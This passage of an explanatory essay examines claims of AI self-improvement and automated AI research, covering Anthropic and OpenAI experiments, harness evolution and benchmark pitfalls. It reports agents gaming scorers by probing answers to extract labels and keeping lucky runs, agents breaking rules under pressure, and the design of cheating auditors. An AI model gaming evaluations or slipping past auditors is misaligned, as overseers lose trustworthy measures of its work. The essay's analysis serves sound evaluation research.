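The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, because they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had more time, since two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours. Still, some of the agents' ideas were unusual, and several worked in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method recovered 75% of the gap by keeping only the training examples whose labels matched those of examples with similar internal representations in the strong model.

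People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the metric. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered just under 69% of the gap, almost three times as much as the researchers had. A few vague suggestions from people seem to have added nearly 30 percentage points, although the team made this comparison only once. Detailed instructions about how to work made the results worse.

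The 97% is not strictly a held-out result, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Agents also changed single answers to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries in which it detected such gaming.

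Results on tasks not used in the search are better evidence. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics. On coding it recovered 47%, about double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had recovered 78% of the gap on the chat task, so the 97% method may never have been tried in production. The team also suspects that it got too little useful information out of the large model. There is therefore no evidence that the project's discoveries would improve Claude, although one weak trial of one method doesn't show that the others would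 fail.

### Training recipes, with and without human ideas

In a later Anthropic project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests.

For each kind of failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read one another's results and a shared survey of published methods, then proposed training recipes, each with its own data and code. A monitoring model rejected any recipe that broke the rules, for instance by copying answers from a stronger model. Each accepted recipe was used to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

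The evaluator used three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the recipe had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a recipe scored zero overall if the score on even one benchmark did not improve. Chen and colleagues also disqualified recipes that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

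Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top recipe beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. They then used these benchmarks to choose which leading recipes to test further, so the benchmarks no longer counted as held-out. They did not base that choice on Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen recipes did better than the untrained model on Petri for almost every failure, and their gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

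The measured improvement depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. According to the commentary *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, agents that optimised for a single benchmark on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Their recipe closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and −11.9% on a third, where the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

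Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 safety researchers, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' best recipe beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upward, and the best human ideas were sometimes fairly close. On deception, the six human proposals closed an average of 20% of the gap, against 85% for the agents, but the agents' best recipe performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

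In a separate experiment, the team started 30 new runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it first, but could then change or abandon it. Both groups did about equally well.

Both groups of agents started from human ideas, since they read the same survey of published research, and the seeded runs had only one idea more. The comparison therefore does not show that the agents could do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the recipes used the same basic technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a method published in 2023. Without the survey, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although the team ran each version only once. Much of the credit for these recipes belongs to researchers outside the project.

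The result also seems to conflict with the April project, where starting directions helped a great deal. The quality of existing methods may explain the difference. Published methods for weak-to-strong supervision had recovered only 23% of the gap, so agents that all settled on familiar ideas would do badly. Sycophancy and deception already had methods that worked, so an agent could do well by refining them. If that is right, human direction helps most on problems that nobody has yet found a good approach to.

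### Training a stronger model, and learning from it

In these experiments, strong Claude agents trained much smaller models. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and brought the early version to 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

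Of Anthropic's experiments, this one comes closest to a model improving its successor, and it worked at production scale. But the task was easier than Anthropic's own, because the early version had already received some alignment training and Sonnet 5 optimised for the same audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with failures outside the ten.

The Opus 4.8 agents and Sonnet 5 kept notes on what they had tried, but their weights did not change. *AI Trains AI* describes a small public project by the engineer Dan Austin in which the agent doing the research is itself trained. The agent, built on an open-weight Qwen model, writes a plan for training a much smaller model. Software carries out the plan and tests the small model on hidden questions. The result becomes part of a reward used to update the agent's weights, so that it writes better plans in future.

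After 54 rounds of updates, the agent submitted fewer plans that failed to run, and its small models scored higher. Some of what it had learned was simple, such as choosing the larger of two permitted starting models, which it did 42% of the time at first and 95% later. On a type of task it had not trained on, its average score rose from 0.399 to 0.545 and then fell to 0.492.

Austin still chose the tasks, the reward formula, the permitted models and the budget. In an earlier run, a bug kept the tool-use part of the reward, which had a weight of 0.4, from ever registering anything, but the total reward rose anyway. Austin found the error, threw away the trained agent and started again.

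### GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna

OpenAI made a bolder claim in July 2026, when it released three GPT-5.6 models called Sol, Terra and Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company said that Sol had carried out Luna's post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text acquires particular skills and behaviour. A researcher had given Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right training configurations, choose processors, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

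Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol had not invented a complete recipe. Its task was to adapt the configuration to a smaller model and run it. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

Luna's weights changed, while Sol's stayed the same. OpenAI chose the goal, and its staff had already decided most of the training recipe. This counts as automating a substantial engineering job, but it is much weaker evidence that Sol can design a successor. The people who wrote the original configuration should get much of the credit for Luna's training.

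OpenAI published the prompt with parts blacked out. The Decoder's account also does not make clear how often people stepped in, how Sol changed the configuration, or who judged whether the resulting model was good enough. Without a comparison between Sol's version and one that people had adapted, nobody outside the company can tell whether Sol's choices made Luna better or whether the existing recipe would have worked nearly as well with a few obvious changes.

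OpenAI was more restrained in its safety assessment than in its presentation. It judged that none of the three models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In one test, agents had five hours to train a small open-source model to perform better on a given benchmark. Sol and Terra did better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found that they "do not yet reliably design and execute full post-training recipes". METR also judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. These findings are compatible with Liu's account, because adapting a recipe that works is easier than designing one for an unfamiliar model.

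### How much does it matter that people set the goal?

| Case | What changed | What stayed fixed | Who set the goal | Who or what scored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's harness | The base model, the archive and the rule for picking parents | Zhang and colleagues | Coding benchmarks |
| Training-speed test | A training program | Claude and the correctness checks | Anthropic | A timer |
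| Weak-to-strong project | The student's weights | Claude, the data and the metric | Wen and colleagues | A scoring program |
| Training recipes | Small models' weights | Claude, the benchmarks and the rules | Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks, some graded by a language model |
| Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | An early Opus 4.8's weights | Sonnet 5 and the training method | Chen and colleagues | Petri |
| Austin's project | The agent's weights and a small model's | The tasks, reward formula and budget | Austin | A hidden test |
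| Sol and Luna | Luna's weights | Sol and most of the configuration | OpenAI | Sol checked the run; who judged Luna is unclear |

None of these systems changed the research agenda. The weak-to-strong agents came closest, since they designed their own experiments, but they couldn't decide to study something else. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's article on AI that builds itself, argued in Import AI (2026) that the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively.

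A sceptic can therefore describe all of these loops as optimisation under supervision, in which people decide what counts as better and what the system may alter, and the system searches. Zoph and Le's 2016 controller worked this way, and used its reward to update its own weights, as in Austin's project. The newer agents search a far larger space and need much less help, but people still set the goal.

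How people set the goal also affects the result. With one benchmark instead of several, Anthropic's agents produced a recipe that could make a model worse. Austin's agent had a broken reward, and its score went up as it improved at the wrong thing. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* concludes that the scarce resource is good evaluation, which people still build by hand. This makes the loops hard to extend to problems that nobody knows how to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research on such problems could produce convincing but badly misleading assurances, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anybody.

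Anthropic accepts that people still choose which problems to work on, but argues that progress depends on this less than sceptics suppose. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, fix what breaks and try again, and Claude is now very good at that. An engineer who halves the cost of training has advanced AI even if a manager chose the target, and it would be odd to hold a model to a stricter standard. Running many experiments may also make up for poor research taste. Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether research needs taste at all, or only a diverse enough set of attempts.

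Anthropic adds that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good judgment, because each person could direct far more work. It estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and AI does the rest instantly, the same staff could complete up to 20 times as many projects.

Both views can be right up to a point, because the sceptic is talking about control and Anthropic about speed. A company could move many times faster while people chose every goal. They disagree about how much research comes with a score that people can trust, and how much work it takes to create one. In the weak-to-strong project, Anthropic's researchers built three sets of test data, removed patterns that a model could exploit and tried to patch the loopholes that the agents found. Anthropic's statement that "direction-setting was the only meaningful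 role a human played" leaves out this work. If building and checking evaluations takes another 20% of the work, the limit falls from 20 times as many projects to four times as many.

The evidence for Anthropic's view grew stronger between April and August 2026. The method from the weak-to-strong project had no measurable effect on a production model, whereas Sonnet 5's training data raised an early Opus 4.8's score most of the way to the released version's. But the August project covered only failures researchers already knew how to measure, so it supports Anthropic's view of incremental work on known problems and provides little evidence about problems that still lack a good test.

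There is less evidence that improvements compound. Among these cases, only the Darwin Gödel Machine has a comparison showing that earlier improvements helped the system find later ones, and those were improvements to a harness. A similar test for weights would have each newly trained model do the research in the next round, and compare the results with a run in which the original model did all the research. People would still have to write the hidden tests for both runs.

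## How can a benchmark gain overstate what the system did on its own?

Claims that a system improved itself usually rest on two benchmark scores, one from before the system changed something and one from after. Readers can attribute the difference to the wrong cause even when both scores are accurate.

Suppose somebody advertised the leaf-disease project with the sentence "Our agent raised accuracy from 88% to 91.8%". Ben's basic script scored 88%, and 91.8% was the best of the agent's 60 recipes on the validation photographs. Five things other than the agent's skill at research could explain part of the 3.8 points:

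1. **The base model.** It may have memorised a published recipe for plant photographs, in which case almost any harness around it would have produced the same one.
2. **A search space or harness that people designed.** Ben's script may have put so many good recipes within reach that random changes would have worked nearly as well.
3. **Extra computing.** The agent had 60 hours of training time. Ben might have done as well by hand with the same 60 hours.
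4. **Selection on the test.** The highest of 60 scores is partly luck.
5. **A weak or exploitable evaluator.** If most of the diseased leaves lay on the same grey table, a recipe could learn to recognise the table, and the scoring script would count its answers as correct.

Selection and a weak evaluator inflate the score. The base model, the search space and extra computing can all produce a real improvement, but the agent may perform worse than expected on the next project without them.

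### The best of 100 equal agents

Suppose a team makes 100 versions of an agent, and every version has a 50% chance of solving any given task. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, each version solves 100 on average, but luck spreads the scores out. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the team should expect its best version to score

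50% + 2.5 × 3.5 points ≈ 59%.

A graph of the best score so far would reach about 55% after ten versions and 59% after 100. It would look like a learning curve, even though no version is better than any other.

If the team runs the winner on 200 new tasks, its expected score is 50%, because luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. But if the team dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same new tasks, it is again selecting by score. A larger benchmark also reduces the effect of luck. With 2,000 tasks, the best of 100 equally good versions would score only about 53%.

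Real versions usually descend from one another and fail on many of the same tasks, so their scores are less independent and the bias is often smaller than nine points. Researchers can also select among whole runs of an experiment. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other agents, and each builder tried three times. GPT-5.4's three software-repair agents scored 16.8%, 50.0% and 6.8% on a hidden test. A team that published only its best run would have reported 50%, about twice the average.

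Selecting on the test was a common problem in work on harness evolution, in which an agent repeatedly revises the harness around a fixed model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies used a benchmark's own tests to guide the search and then reported scores on that benchmark. In their own experiments, they divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents perform by typing commands, into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the evolved harness scored 63.2% on the final tasks, the same as the original harness.

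This is good evidence against a large gain, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a modest one. One extra success raises a run's score by 2.9 points, so the test could easily miss a true improvement of four or five points.

### What extra computing can do

An agent that solves a task half the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. If a test can pick out the successful attempt, the agent looks nearly perfect even though it has not improved.

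Wang and colleagues therefore compared harness evolution with simply trying again. Each method got five rounds on Terminal-Bench. In one setting, the agents could use the benchmark's tests to check their work and choose an answer. In the other, they had to rely on their own judgment. The average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were:

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
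| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| One harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Plain repetition did best in both settings. Without this comparison, a reader might have credited the revised harnesses with a gain of about eight points that came mostly from extra attempts.

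The comparison is weaker evidence of which method is more useful. Few users have a reliable test for every task, and making five attempts at each task costs about five times as much as making one. A harness that was actually better would keep its advantage without repeated attempts.

Harness changes did help in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing, and scores depend on how efficiently the agent finishes compared with people. With a budget of 2,000 actions and a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games. When it could also write notes, skills and tools for itself, it averaged 77.5. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2 with the same change. The extra points did not come from extra moves, but each agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing, so these results don't show that the agents became better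 at games in general. People had also built the strong harness that the agents started from.

Running time matters in the same way. *EdgeBench bucket*, the results page for a benchmark of 134 day-long tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. GPT-5.5 scored 48.4 after twelve hours, so a comparison that gave Claude only six would have wrongly put GPT-5.5 ahead. Bespoke Labs also found that rankings on AutoResearchExam, its benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks, change with the time allowed.

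### When random search did almost as well

For several years, neural architecture search algorithms were credited with design work that people had done. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search*, by 2018 automatically found networks had outperformed hand-designed ones on some tasks, including image classification and object detection. These results made the algorithms seem to have become better designers than people.

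A simple way to check how much an algorithm contributed is to replace it with random choice and keep everything else the same. Li and Talwalkar (2019) did this in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, using one benchmark for predicting text and one for recognising small images. A random search that stopped training unpromising networks early did at least as well on both as ENAS, a leading search method. A second version, in which the candidate networks shared trained weights, did better still and produced the best text result that any architecture search had achieved.

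*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets, then trained more than 200 architectures from one popular search space. On a standard image test, all of these architectures scored within one percentage point of each other. The training procedure affected scores much more than the choice of architecture did. The network's overall layout, which people had fixed by hand, also mattered more than the individual operations that the search chose.

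Suppose a hand-designed network scores 94.0%, a random pick from a search space averages 96.8%, and the search algorithm's pick scores 97.0%. A paper could truthfully report a gain of three points over human design. But 2.8 of those points come from the search space and the training procedure, which people made, and only 0.2 from the search.

Random search doesn't always come so close. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested it on NASBench-101, a standard collection of architectures with known results. Random search averaged 93.66% accuracy, while an ideal choice would have reached 94.18%, and a large gap remained even after 2,000 networks. The ideal choice would make about 8% fewer errors, so a better search method has room to improve results there.

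The check is still useful now that language models take part in the search. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compares search methods within a single space. Random search and an evolutionary algorithm each did best on three of the six tasks, so the space evidently contained many good architectures. Most of the credit for finding one should go to whoever designed the space, whether a person or a model.

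### Keeping the base model fixed

Part of an agent's benchmark gain can come from its harness, just as part of an algorithm's gain can come from its search space. Companies often release harnesses and base models together, which makes it easy to mistake a better harness for a better model. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by having one model rewrite the harness that another model uses. In the main comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always performs the tasks, so differences in the task-performing model's ability cannot explain the results.

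DeepSeek-V4-Flash starts with a minimal harness, with one tool for running commands and one for submitting an answer. The model being tested has up to 48 hours and 20 rounds to improve this harness, and can see the results on 160 practice tasks. The finished harness is then tested on 448 hidden tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, raising the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 45.8. A combination of three harnesses that people had built for different kinds of task scored 47.5.

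The 16.6-point gain is real, but most of it came from tasks that involve searching for information. The original harness had no dedicated web tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some. The score on these tasks rose from 11.7 to 44.5. The reported figures imply that they make up two-fifths of the overall score, so they account for about 13 of the 16.6 points. Writing the tools was useful engineering, but the gain would have been much smaller if the original harness had included an ordinary search tool.

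Claims about beating human designers need similar care. On general agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness scored 59.4 and the human-built one scored 56.3, a difference of two tasks out of 64. The human-built harness led by 1.2 points overall. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so neither difference is large enough to mean much.

The benchmark uses tasks chosen because harnesses matter on them. 2,329 candidate tasks were tried with 12 harnesses, and those on which better harnesses did no better were removed. This makes the benchmark more sensitive, but probably also makes gains larger than they would be on an ordinary mix of tasks. Four models wrote the harnesses used for this selection, and three of them later took the top three places. They may be the best at the job, but the selection could also have favoured tasks that suit how they work.

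A strong model might do well at harness evolution because it writes better harness updates or because it uses them better. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured these abilities separately. Updates written by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, helped almost as much as Claude Opus 4.6's. Mid-level models benefited most from updates, and weak models gained little.

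Evo-Bench suggests that the model writing the harness matters more than Lin and colleagues' results indicate, since the gains ranged from 6.2 points for the small model Gemma-4-31B to 16.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lin and colleagues had models update a harness while working through a stream of tasks, whereas Evo-Bench requires a model to build most of a harness from almost nothing. A small model may be able to write a good tip but not build a reliable web browser.

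### When the comparison is with human work

Lu, Wang and colleagues also kept the underlying model fixed in the Meta-Agent Challenge. A coding agent had 12 or 24 hours to build another agent for one of five kinds of problem. The new agent had to use an assigned model, either Qwen3-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5, and was scored on a hidden test. Only 5 of the 39 combinations of coding agent and problem beat the human baseline on average, one of them by 0.2 points.

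Three of those five wins, in mathematics, science and competitive programming, are less impressive than they sound. The only baseline described for them is a minimal agent with standard prompts, which nobody had tried to optimise. The best agents for these problems sampled many answers and took a majority vote, which is another way of using extra computing, although the challenge limited how much they could use. For the other two, software and command-line tasks, the baseline was the better of two agent frameworks that engineers had built.

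The agent Claude Opus 4.7 built for command-line tasks is a stronger case. It averaged 39.3%, against 32.6% for the best human-built framework, and its worst run beat the framework's best run. Opus 4.7 was the newest builder in the study and is now several generations old, so 5 in 39 probably understates what current models could do.

A human baseline is just as important when agents train a model's weights. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for PostTrainBench, in which an agent carries out a model's post-training. GPT-5.6 Sol started from Qwen3-4B, which averaged 4.5%, and produced a version that scored 36.5%. This increase is eightfold partly because a model that has not yet learned to answer questions gets very few points. The human baseline, the official version by Qwen3-4B's developers, scored 44.8%.

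The two versions also differ by task in ways the average doesn't show. Sol's version was better at calling software tools (93.5% against 84.0%) and much worse at open-ended requests (13.6% against 49.2%). A company that wanted a general assistant would prefer the official version more strongly than the averages suggest.

### Improving without a benchmark to aim at

In all these experiments, people chose the tasks and the score, and the agents could see how well they were doing on practice problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *Aspire*. An agent gets only a broad goal in ordinary language, something like "become a better physicist". It has to decide what the goal means, find training data, write its own practice tests and judge whether it has improved. It never sees the 520 expert-written questions that determine its final score.

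The agents had no trouble carrying out the steps of training a model or editing a harness. But training rarely produced gains, and those gains were unstable. Further training sometimes erased them. Agents often trained on data that did not match the goal and relied on narrow tests they had written themselves. The best evolved harness scored below Qwen-Agent, which engineers had built.

The contrast with Evo-Bench, where the best evolved harness roughly matched human work, suggests that much of an agent's success at improving a score comes from having access to the score, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. *RSI-Env* (2026) tests this more directly by giving the same system different amounts of guidance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the system started at 12.4%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Its score fell to 9.0% when it was told only to improve in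 general, rose to 14.6% when it was told to get better at acting as an agent, and rose to 18.0% when it could also see benchmark results.

Benchmark feedback did not improve every score. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the system's score fell from 82.0% to 65.6% with benchmark feedback, but rose to 88.0% when the system was told to improve its knowledge. That version did worse on a test of difficult science questions. A report that included only the target benchmark in each case would have shown steady improvement.

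*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much people's instructions contribute. It gives agents the same research tasks with a full description of the method, with only the method's name, or with only the goal and the data. If an agent scores much lower without the description, the person who wrote the description deserves much of the credit for the original result.

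### Gains from a model that never changed

Some reported gains are too small to distinguish from noise. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own answers and ran an untrained copy through the same tests. Any improvement in the untrained copy had to be a measurement error. The study found seven such errors, each of which could have reversed a conclusion.

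One mistake was to test each problem only once. Between two runs on 200 mathematics problems, the untrained copy appeared to learn six problems and forget nine, even though it was supposed to give its most likely answer each time. The main cause was that servers process many requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. When the team sent requests one at a time, the number of problems whose result changed fell from 16 to 4.

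Another error affected claims that a model had learned to solve problems it previously could not. A common method counts a problem as newly solved if the model failed every attempt before training and succeeded at least once afterwards. With 128 attempts per problem in each round, the untrained copy failed 25 competition problems in the first round and solved 7 of them in the second, which this method would count as newly solved.

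False gains can appear because a model may fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row. If it then tries another 128 times, it has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once, even without training. Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains, but when Xu, Yan and colleagues made 110 such comparisons between tests of the untrained model, about 6% of the previously failed problems still counted as learned.

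A stricter method replaced this one and compared each trained model with 1,408 attempts per problem by the untrained model. It also included distillation, a form of training that ought to work, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Distillation improved performance on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while three forms of self-training improved performance on at most two. Self-training also worsened performance on 88 to 106 of 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, when noise would explain about eight.

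Distillation clearly taught the model something, but much of the credit belongs to the stronger model that supplied the answers. Self-training can still be useful, because it may make a model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve some of the time. The study covers only three rounds of light training on one fairly small model, so other forms of self-training may do better.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a benchmark gain that apparently overstated what the system did on its own. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote its own practice tasks, and an interpreter, which is software that runs programs, computed the correct answers. The researchers set their criteria for success in advance. They tested three separately trained copies of the model on 889 questions, none of which the original model had answered correctly. The copies answered 38, 31 and 34 questions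 correctly after the first round of training, and 67, 83 and 59 after the third.

The scores are still low, at about 8% of the exam, but all three copies improved at every round. The results were less clear in a related experiment with four new copies, which gained 97 answers and lost 76 in the third round, a difference that could be due to chance. The interpreter's correct answers may have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because one of the unsuccessful methods in *Phantom Gains* also trained only on answers known to be correct.

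### Who grades the answers

A computer can grade a mathematics problem that has a single right answer. Grading a report or a conversation requires a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a language model often applies it. If the system being improved also writes the rubric, it can raise its score by making the rubric easier to satisfy.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system in which the same model performs tasks and revises both its harness and the rubrics. The rubrics need to change because a rubric written for a weak agent may miss a stronger agent's mistakes. But the final scores come from each benchmark's own evaluator, so an easier rubric cannot raise them directly.

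Language-model judges can also be biased. Some tend to favor the first of two answers they are shown. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a standard remedy of showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting a tie as half a win. A score of 50% then means that the judge rates the two systems as equally good.

Changing the order of the answers does not help if a judge prefers answers that resemble its own. Suppose two models are equally good, and the judge comes from the same family as one of them. The judge decides 80% of comparisons on merit, and each model wins half of these. In the other 20%, the judge picks the related model, which therefore wins 40% + 20% = 60% of the time in either order. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output suggests this concern is realistic.

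If a judge always overrates one model family's answers by the same amount, the bias cancels out when a model is compared with its own earlier version, but not when it is compared with a competitor from another family. In Evo-Bench, the judge was Qwen3.7-Plus and one of the competitors was Qwen3.7-Max. Any bias in the main results was probably small, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced the answers and Qwen3.7-Max influenced them only through the harness it had written.

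The Meta-Agent Challenge used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for cheating, including in runs by Claude models. To check this auditor, Lu, Wang and colleagues ran eight trials that put agents under strong pressure to break the rules. Agents broke them in seven, and the auditor's verdicts matched a human reviewer's in all eight. In the main experiment, the auditor flagged 5 of 117 runs, at least four of them by OpenAI's or Google's models. Those models may have cheated more, but eight trials are too few to show that the auditor is equally strict with every company's models. It would be worth having people or another company's model review the Claude runs too.

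Exploiting an evaluator means raising the score without doing the task better, for example by obtaining hidden answers or secretly using a stronger model than the rules allow. None of the five flagged runs gained from this, because the answers and the scoring program were in a separate environment that the agents could not open. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, by contrast, some agents used unlimited scoring to work out the correct labels. Checking for exploits afterwards finds only those the auditor recognises, so it is better to prevent them by keeping the evaluator where agents cannot access it.

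### Controls to look for, and gains that survived them

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Qiankai Xu, 2026) gives an idea of how much of a gain remains after several of these controls. The study started with a 49-line harness. In each of five rounds, a model attempted 60 new tasks, read the records of its attempts and edited the harness it was running on. The base model never changed. The software accepted any edit that ran properly and stayed within a length limit. It did not compare scores, so it could not pick the version that had scored best by luck.

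On tasks that played no part in this process, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness averaged 5.0 points more than the original over three separate runs, with a gain of at least 4.5 in each. This put it about level with OpenAI's own harness, Codex. GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and roughly matched Claude Code. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its own score by 9.2 points. It had shortened each conversation's stored history so much that it deleted users' requests.

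On five benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol had never worked on, the average gain was 12.5 points, but nearly all of it came from one benchmark. The original harness had often crashed on that benchmark when a command printed too much text, and truncating the text raised the score from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be chance. Sol's gains came almost entirely from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. The evolved harness let the model finish more tasks, but there is little sign that it improved the model's reasoning.

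| Possible error | Control to look for | A gain that survived it |
|---|---|---|
| The base model supplied the ability | The same model before and after, with an untrained copy put through the same tests | Distillation, on 8 to 11 of 22 hard problems (Xu, Yan and colleagues) |
| People's design supplied the gain | Random search in the same space, or a good human-built harness | Claude Opus 4.7's command-line agent, 39.3% against 32.6% (Lu, Wang and colleagues) |
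| Extra computing supplied the gain | Repeated attempts with the same budget | Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, from 43.3 to 77.5 (Wang and colleagues) |
| The team picked a lucky result | Hidden tasks that nobody used for choosing, and the average of all runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's harness, up 5.0 points (Qiankai Xu) |
| The evaluator was weak or exploitable | Scoring that the agent cannot reach, an audit, and judges from more than one family | The same 5.0 points, with no confirmed cheating (Qiankai Xu) |

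A result can pass one of these controls and fail another. For example, a hidden test would not have shown that random search was as good as ENAS, because the networks found by both methods worked on new data. Qiankai Xu's study has no comparison with repeated attempts. Sol's evolved harness uses extra computing to make the model review much of its work in a fresh conversation, so running the original harness twice and keeping the better answer might also have gained some of the five points.

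## Can an AI system be named as author or inventor?

Careful controls can show that an AI system, and not the people around it, produced a result, but they don't settle whether the system can be named as an author or inventor. Publishers and courts have almost all ruled that it cannot. Their reasons differ, and some could weaken as AI systems improve.

### What publishers allow

In the winter of 2022–2023 some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author, and journals had to decide quickly whether to accept this. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the range of early opinion. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough. Thorp, the editor of *Science*, wanted neither AI authors nor any use of AI in preparing manuscripts. Most journals settled between these positions and let researchers use AI if they disclose it,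 but not name it as an author.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, bars AI tools from authorship because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". The ICMJE likewise recommends that journals not list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. In 2023 arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, told researchers not to list AI language tools as authors and said that each person who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of its contents, however they were generated. arXiv's rule is stricter than the one McNutt and colleagues proposed for human teams, in which authors answer personally only for their own part.

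The main machine-learning conferences have similar policies. ICML and ICLR have instructed authors that language models are not eligible for authorship. In its 2025 rules, NeurIPS held human authors responsible for everything in the paper and asked them to describe any model that formed an important or unusual part of their method. Agents4Science, a small conference held online in October 2025, instead required an AI system as first author because its organisers wanted to study openly what such papers look like.

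The October edition of the European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) leaves accountability with researchers and their institutions. In the May edition, the Commission wrote that AI systems are "neither authors nor co-authors" because authorship implies agency and responsibility. The October edition adds guidance on agents. The Commission considers oversight and accountability more important for agents because they have greater autonomy.

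### The accountability argument

Nearly all of these rules rest on one short argument:

1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
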